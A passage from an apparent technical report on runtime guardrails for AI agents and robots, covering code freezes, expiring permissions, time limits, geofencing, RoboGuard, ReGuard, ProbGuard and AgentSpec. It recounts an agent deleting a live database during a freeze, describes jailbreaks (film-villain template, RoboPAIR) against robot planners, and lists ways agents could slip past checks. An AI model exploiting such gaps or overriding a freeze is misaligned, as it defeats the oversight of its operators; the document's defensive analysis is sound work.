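Tom's Hardware took Masad's announcement to mean that a freeze would now hold. SaaStr doubted that plan mode would enforce one, and the doubt seems right. Plan mode is a setting that users turn on or off in their conversation with the agent. It has no start or end date, and it protects nothing once somebody turns it off to get other work done.

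Lemkin's freeze existed only as text that the agent had read. No program between the agent and the database stored the freeze dates, so none could block the deletion.

### A freeze in the policy

A gateway can enforce a freeze with a short rule. Suppose the freeze covers the weekend of 18 to 20 July:

```
forbid any tool that changes the live system
when now >= 2025-07-18 00:00 UTC
 and now <  2025-07-21 00:00 UTC
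```

Amazon's AgentCore supports time-based conditions. The policy engine supplies the current time, according to AWS's *時間型政策支援* (the Chinese edition of its guide to time-based policies), so the model can't get past the rule by writing a different date. AWS keeps these conditions separate from rules about a session's history. Opening a new session resets an agent's spending total but doesn't change the time.

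The rule needs a list of the tools that change the live system, and that list may be hard to write. If one tool accepts any database command, the gateway receives the same tool name for a lookup and a deletion, so it has to analyse the command itself or block lookups too. Splitting the tool into a read-only tool and one that can also write would make the freeze much easier to enforce.

AWS's samples also show how clock conditions can go wrong. One is meant to allow refunds throughout January 2025, but it requires a time before 23:59:59 on 31 January, so it ends a second early. Another allows refunds in "business hours", from 9:00 to 17:00 UTC every day, including Sundays. AWS lists no day-of-the-week function for these conditions.

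The engine works only in UTC, and AWS tells customers to convert their local times. For a shop in New York, 9:00 to 17:00 is 14:00 to 22:00 UTC in winter. If nobody edits the policy in spring, the window runs from 10:00 to 18:00 local time all summer.

In Los Angeles the same working day runs from 17:00 to 01:00 UTC in winter. If the author copies AWS's pattern, the condition requires a time of day that is both after 17:00 and before 01:00, which is impossible. In a `permit`, this mistake blocks every refund, and somebody will complain within a day. In a `forbid`, it is much worse because a nightly freeze never applies, and nobody notices until the agent changes something at night. To fix the condition, the author has to join the two comparisons with "or".

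Companies enforced freezes in deployment software before they had AI agents. Argo CD, an open-source program that installs new versions of software on servers, lets an administrator define windows that allow or deny installations. According to Argo CD's *Sync Windows*, each window has a schedule, a length and an optional time zone. A deny window overrides an allow window. If no window matches an application, Argo CD permits every installation, so a misspelt application name can leave a system outside the freeze.

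An administrator can also exempt installations that a person starts by hand. This helps in an emergency, but an agent with that person's login could use the exemption too, and an agent with administrator rights could edit the window. A window in Argo CD also doesn't cover commands sent straight to a database. If Lemkin's app had used Argo CD, a deny window could have stopped the agent from installing new code, but it wouldn't have stopped the deletion.

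### Permissions that expire

A time window can also apply to the agent's permission instead of to a tool. After the incident, SaaStr advised letting agents reach live systems only with "explicit, temporary authorization". *AgentCap* (2026) describes one way to do this. A policy engine issues a signed token that specifies the agent, the action, the resource, the issue and expiry times, and the number of calls allowed. Before each action, the gateway checks that the token is still valid, hasn't been revoked and has calls left. If the agent passes its authority to a second agent, the second token can't expire later than the first.

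*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues for short-lived permissions because an attacker who takes over an agent can use a permission only until it expires. An attacker who gets in one hour into an eight-hour token's life has seven hours left, while a 15-minute token allows at most 15 minutes, provided that renewal isn't automatic. In the paper's design, a controller renews long-lasting permissions at intervals and logs each renewal. If the controller grants every renewal request, the short lifetime no longer limits the attacker, though the log may help someone notice the attack.

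Having a person approve each renewal would avoid that, but a 15-minute token needs 31 renewals to last eight hours. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that frequent requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. It also points out that an expiry time often doesn't match how long the task takes. The agent may finish early and keep a permission it no longer needs, or the token may expire halfway through the work.

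*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system for coding agents that withdraws a permission when the subtask ends rather than at a set time. In the paper's example, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests, gets access to the second file when it asks, and loses that access when the subtask ends. This fits the task more closely than a time limit does, but something has to decide correctly that the subtask is over.

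### A limit on running time

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, define limits for a whole run. Their contract specifies what the agent receives and must produce, which tools it may use, what resources it may consume and how long it may work. The time limit consists of a start time and a duration τ, and the agent may continue while

t_now − t_start ≤ τ.

A run that starts at 16:00 with a one-hour limit has to stop at 17:00. A program outside the agent checks the elapsed time before each action and halts the agent once the limit has passed.

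The agent can also receive updates on its remaining budget, but Ye and Tan don't rely on it to act on them. Other work suggests that this is wise. A model processes text and has no direct measure of elapsed time, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains, and the length of a run depends on hardware and tool delays that don't appear in the prompt. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tested agents in negotiations and found that they closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns. Under a real-time limit, they often did much better if they were told how much time was left.

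Ye and Tan begin with a report of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. At an even rate of about $178 an hour, an eight-hour limit would have held the bill to around $1,400. All eight of the agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared already have a timeout.

They ran four experiments, only one of which set time limits. In that one, a model solved 50 logic puzzles in three modes:

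| Mode | Time limit | Reasoning effort | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 30 s | none | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | 60 s | low | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | 90 s | medium | 86% | 10% |

Ye and Tan present this as a trade-off between quality and resources, but their test can't separate the effects of the time limit and the reasoning effort because they changed both together. If timed-out puzzles count as unsolved, 13 of the urgent mode's 15 failures were timeouts, so most of its failures may come from the time limit rather than from wrong answers. The reported average time of 6.9 seconds presumably excludes the timed-out runs, since thirteen 30-second runs would alone bring the average over 50 puzzles to 7.8 seconds.

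The best-known result, a 90% cut in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), comes from a test with no time limit on 70 programming problems. One group of runs had a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, while the other had no token budget and up to six rounds. Average use was 3,461 tokens in the first group and 34,606 in the second. The first group solved 52.9% of the problems and the second solved 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third experiment, on writing crisis messages, token use fell by 23% and quality was similar.

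In the remaining experiment, three agents shared a research task. One had a budget of 40,000 tokens and had used 56,000 when the monitor stopped it. The monitor checks between actions, and Ye and Tan acknowledge that it can't interrupt a single model call, because the token total is known only when the call returns. A time limit checked between actions has the same weakness.

A time limit also depends on when the clock starts. If a scheduler restarts every agent that times out, each restart begins a new hour and the total running time has no limit. Agents can also work in parallel, so ten of them can do ten hours' work before a one-hour deadline. Ye and Tan limit this with shared budgets for tokens, calls and computing time.

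None of the four experiments tested a calendar window. Stopping an agent halfway through changing a database also causes more trouble than timing out on a puzzle, because it leaves the database partly changed rather than just an answer missing.

### A job that starts at 16:50

Suppose an agent is allowed to change a shop's customer database until 17:00. At 16:50 it starts moving 1,200 customer records from an old table to a new one. Each call moves 60 records and takes a minute, so the move needs 20 calls and ends at 17:10. A last call then switches the website to the new table.

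If the gateway checks the time only when the job starts, it allows the whole job. The agent moves 600 records before the window closes at 17:00 and 600 after, then switches the website. The data end up complete, but if something breaks at 17:05, the people who could repair it may have gone home.

If the gateway checks every call, it allows ten calls, one a minute from 16:50 to 16:59, and refuses the next at 17:00. Half of the customers are now in the new table, but the website still reads the old one, so 600 customers may be unable to log in until the window opens the next morning. The agent can't move the records back either, because that is also a change to the database.

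This stricter check enforces the window but leaves the shop worse off. Designing the job differently could prevent the damage. If the agent copied the records and deleted the old table only after the switch, a stop at 17:00 would leave the website working. The database could also treat the move as one transaction, keeping either all of the changes or none. A policy could permit one narrow undo tool after hours, but that tool would need its own careful check.

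Another solution is to refuse the job at 16:50 because it can't finish in time. AWS's scheduled maintenance service has a cutoff setting, which *MaintenanceWindowIdentity* defines as the number of hours before the end of a window when the service stops scheduling new tasks. With a cutoff of one hour, the last job starts before 16:00 and the move waits until the next day. The setting takes only whole hours, so a shop can't choose 20 minutes. Any cutoff also depends on a good estimate of how long the job takes, which should come from earlier runs, not the agent.

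| Check | Records moved by 17:00 | What happens after 17:00 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 | 600 more, then the switch | Complete, 10 minutes late |
| At every call | 600 | Gateway refuses all changes | Customers split between two tables |
| At the start, with a one-hour cutoff | 0 | Nothing | Old table intact, job postponed |

Checking every call works only if the calls are short. If the agent writes all 21 steps into one script and runs it with a single call at 16:50, the gateway checks once and the script runs past 17:00. Stopping it then requires control over the running process, and even that can fail. By default, AWS's maintenance service lets running tasks continue after the cutoff. Customers can choose to cancel them instead, but according to AWS's *cutoffBehavior*, commands running on a server are not guaranteed to stop. For some other kinds of task, cancelling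 only prevents new ones from starting. In Argo CD, an administrator can choose to let an installation finish after its window has closed.

An agent's behaviour after a refusal at 17:00 depends partly on the error message. If the message includes the opening time, the agent can report the half-finished move and wait. If the message is only "denied", the agent may retry all night or look for another tool that reaches the same table. Under Ye and Tan's design, the monitor halts the agent. This prevents both behaviours, but the agent then can't warn anyone about the 600 customers.

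### Actions that take effect later

An agent can also act outside a window without making any call outside it. At 16:55 it might schedule an email to every customer for 20:00, or a job that deletes old records at midnight. The gateway receives only the 16:55 call, which is inside the window.

If the scheduling tool takes the planned time as an argument, the gateway can apply the window to that time as well. The tool then acts on the value the gateway checked, as it does with a refund's amount. The check fails when the call doesn't include the delay, such as when an agent approves a code change at 16:55 and another program installs it overnight.

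When an action takes effect later than the agent's request, the program that carries it out needs its own check at that later time. Argo CD's windows provide this check for installations. An agent can approve code in the afternoon, but Argo CD won't install it during a deny window. The check also covers a change that an agent queues on Thursday before a freeze starts on Friday.

Even if the delayed action falls in an open window, the facts that justified it may have changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a token that carries an expiry time and a fingerprint of the data the decision was based on. The program that performs the action rejects the token if that data has changed. A refund approved at 16:55 would fail at 20:00 if the customer's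 order had changed in between, and the agent would have to request approval again.

### What can happen inside the window

A time window limits when an agent can do harm, and a running-time limit or an expiring token limits how long it can do so. A window is useful if staff are at work while it is open, because they can notice a mistake and reverse it. Limiting the duration also cuts off an agent stuck in a loop.

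Neither limit restricts what the agent does in the time it has. An agent that makes one call a second can make 28,800 calls in an eight-hour day, so a refund agent limited to business hours still needs a cap on total refunds. Even a very short window is long enough for a deletion, since a single command can empty a table.

An enforced freeze on the database would have protected Lemkin's records while it lasted. Once it ended, the agent would have had the same access to the live database as before, and the gateway would have allowed the deletion.

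## Physical zones: keeping robots and drones inside a boundary

A gateway can block a refund before any money moves, but a robot that is already driving towards a person keeps moving for a moment after a guardrail intervenes. The guardrail therefore has to act while there is still room to stop. It also needs the person's current location, which nobody can write into a policy in advance.

### Turning a rule into a place on the map

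*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots that get their plans from a language model. The test robot is a small wheeled vehicle with a camera and a laser scanner. GPT-4o receives the user's request and a map, and writes a plan of function calls such as `goto(ground_21)`. The map lists the regions the robot can drive to, the paths between them, and the objects and people the robot has detected, each linked to a region.

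The owner writes the rules in ordinary language. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. None of them names a specific place, so a second GPT-4o model works through the rules and writes constraints on the regions and objects in the current map. This model receives the rules, the map and a description of the robot's functions, but not the user's request, so the request can't influence the constraints.

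In one of the paper's examples, a person is at the region ground_21. The model turns the rule against harming people into

G(!goto(ground_21)).

This is a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences. The exclamation mark means "not" and G means "at every step", so no step of the plan may send the robot to ground_21. Another operator, F, means "at this step or a later one". The model uses it to keep the robot from blocking an exit:

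G(goto(doorway_1) → F(!goto(doorway_1))).

If the robot goes to the doorway, it must eventually leave. Schneider's result shows that a monitor can't enforce an "eventually" rule by looking only at past steps, but RoboGuard can check one because it receives the whole plan before the robot carries it out. The formula still has a gap because it constrains commands, not positions. Read literally, it allows a plan that drives to the doorway and then answers the user's question, since answering isn't a `goto` command. The robot would still be in the doorway.

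### What happens to an unsafe plan

RoboGuard's second stage converts the constraints into a small state machine, much like Schneider's monitor for files and messages, and feeds the steps of the plan through it, all without a language model. If the machine finishes in an accepting state, the robot gets the plan unchanged.

Ideally, this stage would replace an unsafe plan with the nearest safe one. If a robot plans to check a plant, a printer and a window, and somebody is standing at the printer, the nearest safe plan drops the printer and keeps the other two. Ravichandran and colleagues build on an existing method for finding such compromises, and they describe their own stage as following the proposed plan as closely as the constraints allow. However, when a plan fails, the algorithm they print returns the safety constraints in place of the plan and doesn't search for a nearby one. This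 is safe, because a robot that stands still breaks no "never go there" constraint, but the robot won't check the plant or the window until the planner proposes something else.

The paper also proves that this stage's output satisfies the constraints no matter what the planner proposes, so the remaining failures come from the model that writes the constraints.

### How many unsafe plans got through

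Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful task, such as driving into a person, blocking an emergency exit or finding the worst place to detonate a bomb. They worded each task ten ways, making 70 prompts. They ran every prompt on three maps (small indoor, large indoor and outdoor), adding and removing objects at random, which gave 210 runs per attack.

The planner on its own refused nearly all of these requests when the user made them openly. The researchers therefore used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. One was a fixed template that cast the robot as the villain in a superhero film. Another, RoboPAIR, uses a language model to write a prompt and improve it over several rounds based on the planner's answers.

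| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Film-villain template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with full access to the guardrail's state | not tested | 5.2% |

In the last row, the attacking model could read the map, the constraints and the reasoning behind them, and about 11 of 210 attacks succeeded. RoboGuard depends heavily on that reasoning. When the second model wrote constraints without thinking step by step, the rate in the office-building maps rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. Some of the missed constraints involved objects with two uses, such as a hammer.

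On the real robot, RoboPAIR produced an unsafe plan for all 35 harmful prompts without RoboGuard and for none with it. Zero failures in 35 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

The robot also completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard switched on, but none required it to approach a person. They were errands like inspecting a plant or finding a lost computer. The constraint on ground_21 bans the robot from a region because somebody is there, so a delivery robot under the same constraint couldn't hand over a parcel. Another test included disaster triage, which involves approaching people, but the owner's rules for that scenario left out the general ban on harming people.

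### Other ways into a forbidden region

The planner's `inspect` function also drives the robot to the region where the object is. In the paper's second example, a person is on sidewalk_2, next to a road sign. RoboGuard correctly rejected a plan to go to sidewalk_2 and inspect the sign, because the constraints forbid `goto(sidewalk_2)`. But none of the constraints printed in the paper forbids inspecting the sign, so a plan with only the `inspect` step would satisfy them and still take the robot to sidewalk_2.

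The `goto` function has a similar gap. It finds the shortest path by itself, so banning sidewalk_2 as a destination doesn't stop the robot from driving through it on the way to somewhere else.

A check on the robot's measured position closes both gaps because it applies whichever function caused the movement. An agent also can't evade it by splitting a journey into small steps, as it can split a refund. The check compares every new position with the same boundary, so a hundred moves of 10 cm reach the fence just as one move of 10 m does. But the check also needs the robot's speed and braking distance, which a map of regions doesn't contain. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety.

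### Stopping before the edge

Suppose a robot is 12 m from a boundary and driving straight at it. Its control system takes 0.2 s to react, and then it brakes at 4 m/s². At speed v it covers 0.2v metres before the brakes engage and v²/8 metres while braking. The highest speed at which it can still stop in time solves

0.2v + v²/8 = 12,

which gives v ≈ 9.0 m/s. If the guardrail waited until the robot reached the boundary at that speed, the robot would come to rest about 12 m outside.

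The permitted speed falls as the boundary gets closer, from 6.2 m/s at 6 m to 2.1 m/s at 1 m. A zone therefore needs a speed limit that changes with distance, not just a yes-or-no check at the line.

Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair, so they have to turn to avoid crossing a fence. A small plane flying at 20 m/s that can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² turns in a circle with a radius of 20²/4 = 100 m, so if it is flying straight at a long fence, it must start turning at least 100 m away. The controller in *Geofencing Motion Planning for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* tests whether the aircraft's turning circle intersects the fence, and starts the turn before the aircraft would cross.

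### The barrier condition

Engineers often write a distance-dependent speed limit as a control barrier condition. Let h be the margin to the boundary, positive inside the zone and zero at the edge, and let ḣ be its rate of change. The controller accepts a command only if

ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. For a robot driving straight at the boundary, ḣ is minus its speed, so the condition simply says that the speed may be at most αh. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may do 6 m/s at 12 m, 3 m/s at 6 m and 0.5 m/s at 1 m. If an agent asks for 8 m/s at 12 m, the controller can substitute 6 m/s, the nearest permitted speed, and the robot keeps working.

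The condition guarantees that a robot that starts inside the zone stays inside. Even if the robot approaches the boundary as fast as the condition allows, the margin shrinks as h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A 12 m margin falls to 4.4 m after two seconds and to 8 cm after ten. If something pushes the robot outside, h becomes negative and the right-hand side becomes positive, so the condition requires the robot to move back towards the zone.

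The guarantee depends on the model of the robot. It assumes that the controller has the correct value of h and applies the condition all the time, and that the robot can always carry out a command that satisfies it. The last assumption fails if α is too large for the brakes. With α = 1, the condition permits 12 m/s at 12 m, but a robot that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 18 m to stop from that speed, even with no delay. With α = 0.5, following the limit from 12 m requires braking at 3 m/s², which this robot can do. The designer can also build the braking distance into h, which allows higher speeds, but the result then depends more on knowing how well the brakes work, and a wet floor may be enough to invalidate it.

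When several boundaries apply at once, a robot can be left with no permitted command. For example, if two people walk towards it from opposite ends of a narrow corridor, moving away from one means moving towards the other.

### Wrong positions, moving people and old maps

Small changes to the stopping example show how much depends on measurement:

| Change to the example | Top speed at 12 m |
|---|---|
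| None | 9.0 m/s |
| The measured position may be wrong by 3 m | 7.7 m/s |
| The boundary is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 7.6 m/s |
| A new position reading arrives only once a second | 6.1 m/s |
| The check takes 2 s instead of 0.2 s | 4.6 m/s |

The position error, the walking person and the slow readings together reduce the top speed to 3.6 m/s. A call to a language model can cause a delay like the 2 s check, which is a good reason to leave the final check to a small program in the robot's own controller. Balachandran, Narkawicz and colleagues (2018) worked out similar limits for drones, with formulas for permitted velocity that account for the drone's dynamics, the time between sensor readings and the uncertainty of its position. The researchers checked several of the formulas with a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

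Some robots estimate their position by adding up their own movements, so the error grows during a long task. If the estimate drifts by 1% of the distance travelled, a robot that has driven 500 m may be 5 m from its estimated position. The fence is then off by the same amount, unless the robot corrects its estimate against a fixed landmark.

Maps also go out of date. In one of RoboGuard's tests on the real robot, the user asked the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the robot detected a person, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and blocked the approach. This works if the robot detects people in time and keeps track of them. Someone who walks at 1.5 m/s may be anywhere within 15 m of their last recorded position after ten seconds out of sight. If they have left ground_21, a constraint on that region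 closes it unnecessarily and may leave open the region where they now stand. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as a limitation of their method.

### When DJI replaced its fences with warnings

Drones had physical zones long before language models were used to fly them. DJI, a Chinese manufacturer, introduced its geofencing system in 2013. The drone compared its position from satellite navigation with a map of no-fly zones and, as Fortune (2015) reported, would not enter restricted airspace. In some zones, users with verified accounts could unlock the flight themselves.

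On 13 January 2025, DJI dropped the hard limits in the United States. DJI (2025) says that former Restricted Zones now appear as Enhanced Warning Zones, where the app alerts the pilot but leaves them in control. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* describes the change the same way. DJI had begun a similar update in Europe a year earlier.

A few days later DJI wrote that the system had "always been an educational - not an enforcement - tool". This description is hard to reconcile with DJI's earlier practice. In 2015 DJI told Fortune that its drones would by default not take off in or fly into sensitive locations, and it explained in the same post as the quote above that pilots had to apply for an unlocking licence and wait for a manual review.

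DJI's reasons for the change are more persuasive. Its airport zones followed an international standard and didn't always match official US data, so the fence could be in the wrong place. Pilots with immediate approval from the aviation authority still had to wait for DJI, as did emergency services doing lifesaving work. DJI also points out that regulators never made geofencing compulsory, and says there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe.

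A collision four days before the change shows the weakness of both designs. Newsday's *Man agrees to plead guilty for flying drone that damaged firefighting aircraft* reports that on 9 January a man launched a drone from a parking structure in Santa Monica and flew it more than 1.5 miles towards the Palisades wildfire, where the authorities had prohibited drones. He lost sight of it and it hit a firefighting plane. The US Justice Department announced that he would plead guilty to unsafe operation, and said the plane had to stop fighting the fire for a time. His lawyers told NBC Los Angeles that he had relied on DJI's geofencing and that it had failed. This is only the defence's claim, but the fire began on 7 January, so a map saved before then could not have contained the restriction. The new system has the same weakness, because pilots must connect the app to the internet and click "Update"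 to get new zones.

A warning leaves the decision to the pilot. If the pilot is a language-model agent, the warning becomes another piece of text in its prompt, as Lemkin's code freeze did. Other drones keep the fence in the flight controller. PX4, an open-source autopilot, lets the operator draw a fence, send it to the aircraft and choose what happens on a breach. According to PX4, if the drone is already flying, the controller rejects any new fence that the drone would immediately breach. An agent with the operator's connection might still send a larger fence. A fence in the controller also needs a margin. According to the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, imperfect altitude control can take a drone past its height limit unless the margin setting allows for it.

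### Guards that forecast a violation

The stopping-distance formula works because the robot's motion is simple. When an agent's actions have less predictable effects, a designer can train a model to predict whether a violation is still avoidable. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a guardrail, ReGuard, and tests it on a simulated car. At each step, an agent reads a text description of the road and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car moves at constant speed, so refusing to act wouldn't stop it.

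ReGuard starts from a margin ℓ, here the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The value of a situation is

V = max over ways of acting (min over time ℓ),

which means the smallest margin the car will ever have if it steers as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, a crash is unavoidable even though the car hasn't touched anything yet. For example, a car that needs 20 m to turn away from a long wall is already lost at 15 m.

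Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model with one billion parameters to estimate this value for each possible action, by letting it drive in the simulator and learn from the resulting margins. ReGuard combines a monitor with a fallback. It runs the agent's action if the estimate is positive, and otherwise runs the action with the highest estimate instead.

When ReGuard did all the driving, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the road in 18.8%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of the models used without further training, reached the goal in 39.5%. The comparison isn't quite even, because ReGuard was trained on this simulator. A version with direct access to the simulator's true state reached the goal in 85.2% of runs, so some of the others probably could not have succeeded.

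ReGuard's monitor overestimates how often its fallback can recover. It wrongly rejected about 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible, but it detected only 56% of the actions from which the fallback then failed.

The timing of an intervention mattered as much as the fallback. The researchers also trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and paired it with a fallback that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove for the whole run. Together they did little better than an unguarded agent, because the monitor handed over control too late for the car to turn. With no fallback, the same monitor had the lowest crash rate of all, but only because the simulation ended whenever the monitor triggered a stop, while a real car at that speed would have kept moving.

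ReGuard can also learn limits that aren't physical. In a simulated shop, the margin was the $50 budget minus the cart total, and the agent had five chances to remove items before checkout. ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts, and the small model it was built on met it from five. GPT-4o, without training for the task, also met it from seven. Eight carts are too few to show a real difference between the three.

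In a third test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so its job was to persuade the driver to take it. How much the advice helped depended on the driver. It cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4% for a driver with no particular character, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% for one who ignored advice that didn't seem urgent.

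Training is the main obstacle to wider use. ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, and no such simulator exists for most of the work people give to agents. Pandya and colleagues also trained each guardrail for one fixed safety rule.

### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), first issued as Pro2Guard, forecasts violations by counting what happened in earlier runs. It estimates the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe, while rule-based systems typically react when a violation is imminent. AgentSpec, one such rule-based system, has its own household-robot and driving tests.

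A household agent might be forbidden to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. To enforce this rule with ProbGuard, an expert reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, which are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time has run out. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination of facts to another. In the paper's example, the stove was off with the agent in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 of those times, so ProbGuard gives that change a probability of about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A standard program uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent never reaches the forbidden combination. If this falls below a threshold, say 0.9, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning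 to its prompt.

Wang and Wei tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs for each task:

| Response to a low probability | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
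| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 nearly eliminates unsafe runs, but the agent then finishes only one task in ten. The warning balances safety and task completion much better, because the agent can change its plan and carry on. But the warning is only advice, and about one run in seven was still unsafe. For a risk like a kitchen fire, an owner would probably also want a hard limit, such as a stove that switches itself off.

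The second test used Apollo, a driving system with neural networks and handwritten rules but no language model. ProbGuard warned before every violation in seven scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3, it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The paper also reports a warning 38.66 seconds ahead, but this required a threshold of 0.7. ProbGuard flagged every safe run at that threshold, so the warning does not distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

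Even the threshold that produced no false alarms often left too little time. The average warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios, and only 0.01 seconds ahead in one of them, while the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to do its calculation. The robot in the stopping example takes almost two and a half seconds to react and brake from 9 m/s.

The accuracy of the forecasts also depends on the recorded runs. Wang and Wei calculate that even the weaker of their two statistical guarantees for the driving models would require 185 to 1,016 runs per model, and they used 30. More runs would not fix a bad choice of facts. If an agent has read a planted instruction to leave the kitchen, its next steps are riskier, but the facts about the stove, the room and the clock stay the same, so ProbGuard calculates the same probability.

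## Checking a condition before each action: AgentSpec and NOMOS

A pre-condition check tests a present fact, such as whether a payee is known or a ticket is refundable, without forecasting anything. The test is often a few lines of code. It goes wrong when the information it uses is wrong or when the rule doesn't match what its owner meant.

### A bank transfer in AgentSpec

Suppose a user tells an agent with access to their bank account to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and gets money regularly, so the transfer should go through without fuss. But the user may also have a new colleague called Bob. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, use this example to introduce AgentSpec, a small language for rules about agents:

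```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a proposed transfer. The keyword `check` is followed by a predicate, a function that returns true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". The keyword `enforce` is followed by the response. The agent therefore has to pause and ask the user before any transfer to somebody outside the family.

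The end of the task or a change in the agent's surroundings, such as rain starting, can also trigger a rule. A rule with several predicates applies only when all of them are true. AgentSpec allows any action that matches no rule, whereas Amazon's AgentCore denies actions by default.

A rule can respond in four ways:

- `user_inspection` shows the action to the user. If the user approves, it runs, and otherwise the run ends.
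- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it is about to break and has it choose another action.
- `invoke_action` runs an action that the rule's author chose in advance, such as increasing the distance to the car in front.
- `stop` ends the run.

Ending the run stops the agent from looking for another route to the same result, but it also abandons any harmless work that was left. Self-examination keeps the agent working, but the replacement action comes from the same model that proposed the bad one, so it isn't guaranteed to be safe.

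AgentSpec works inside the program that runs the agent. Wang and colleagues built it into LangChain, a common framework for agents, where it can intervene before an action, after a result and at the end of a task. Its predicates are ordinary Python functions that take about one to three milliseconds to evaluate.

### Three tests with handwritten rules

Wang and colleagues first tested an agent that writes and runs Python code. They gave it 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, and wrote a rule for each kind. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. For two kinds of risk, the agent ignored the risky part of the instructions and wrote 58 harmless programs, which the rules correctly did not flag. Excluding these programs, the rules flagged 91%, which is probably the basis for the paper's claim to have stopped "over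 90%" of unsafe runs.

But a flag only sent the program to a user for inspection. The researchers acted as the user and let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they judged them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. They stopped the other 275. The test included no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

The second test gave a household-robot agent 250 hazardous instructions, such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop, in ten categories. Without AgentSpec, the agent carried out between 0% and 79% of the instructions, depending on the category. With 12 handwritten AgentSpec rules, it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule about pouring covered 96 of the 250 hazards, so the perfect result depends heavily on how similar the cases are.

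The driving test had eight scenarios, such as entering a junction on a red light or driving too fast in fog. The car obeyed the rules in 100% of runs in each scenario, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs. The car was driven by Apollo, which has no language model and was also used in ProbGuard's tests. The scenarios and rules came from FixDrive, an earlier system for repairing illegal driving. The result shows that AgentSpec can express and apply those rules, but it is little evidence of how well AgentSpec would work in other traffic situations.

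### When a predicate is wrong or out of date

The pouring rule stops the robot unless `is_into_wettable_object` returns true. The rule depends entirely on that function to distinguish a houseplant from a laptop, and the function does this with a list of things that may get wet. If someone buys a birdbath and doesn't add it to the list, the robot will refuse to fill it. A houseplant standing on a power strip passes the check, because houseplants are on the list and the function doesn't examine what is underneath.

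The bank rule depends on `is_to_family_member` in the same way. If the function compares names, a payment to the colleague called Bob goes through without the agent asking the user, which is the mistake the rule is meant to prevent. Comparing account numbers fixes this, but if the son changes banks, the agent will ask about a legitimate payment to him. If a relative closes an account and it stays on the list, the function will return true for a payment that should go to a different account.

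If a list of forbidden things is incomplete, it lets harm through. For example, AgentSpec's sample predicate `is_destructive_cmd` looks for dangerous commands such as `rm`, which deletes files. If the agent deletes the files with a command that the predicate doesn't check for, the rule never applies. Gaps in a list of permitted objects or payees cause unnecessary interruptions instead.

For code, the predicates examine the source text before the program runs. One rule flags a program that requests a web address outside an approved list and then outputs something. Wang and colleagues concede that tracking how data moves through the program would be more accurate. A program that downloads and runs a second script would be even harder to catch, because the dangerous commands would be in that script and not in the text the predicate examines.

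A predicate can use the agent's earlier actions, so AgentSpec could enforce a running total, but the bank rule limits only who receives money.

### Reading the live database

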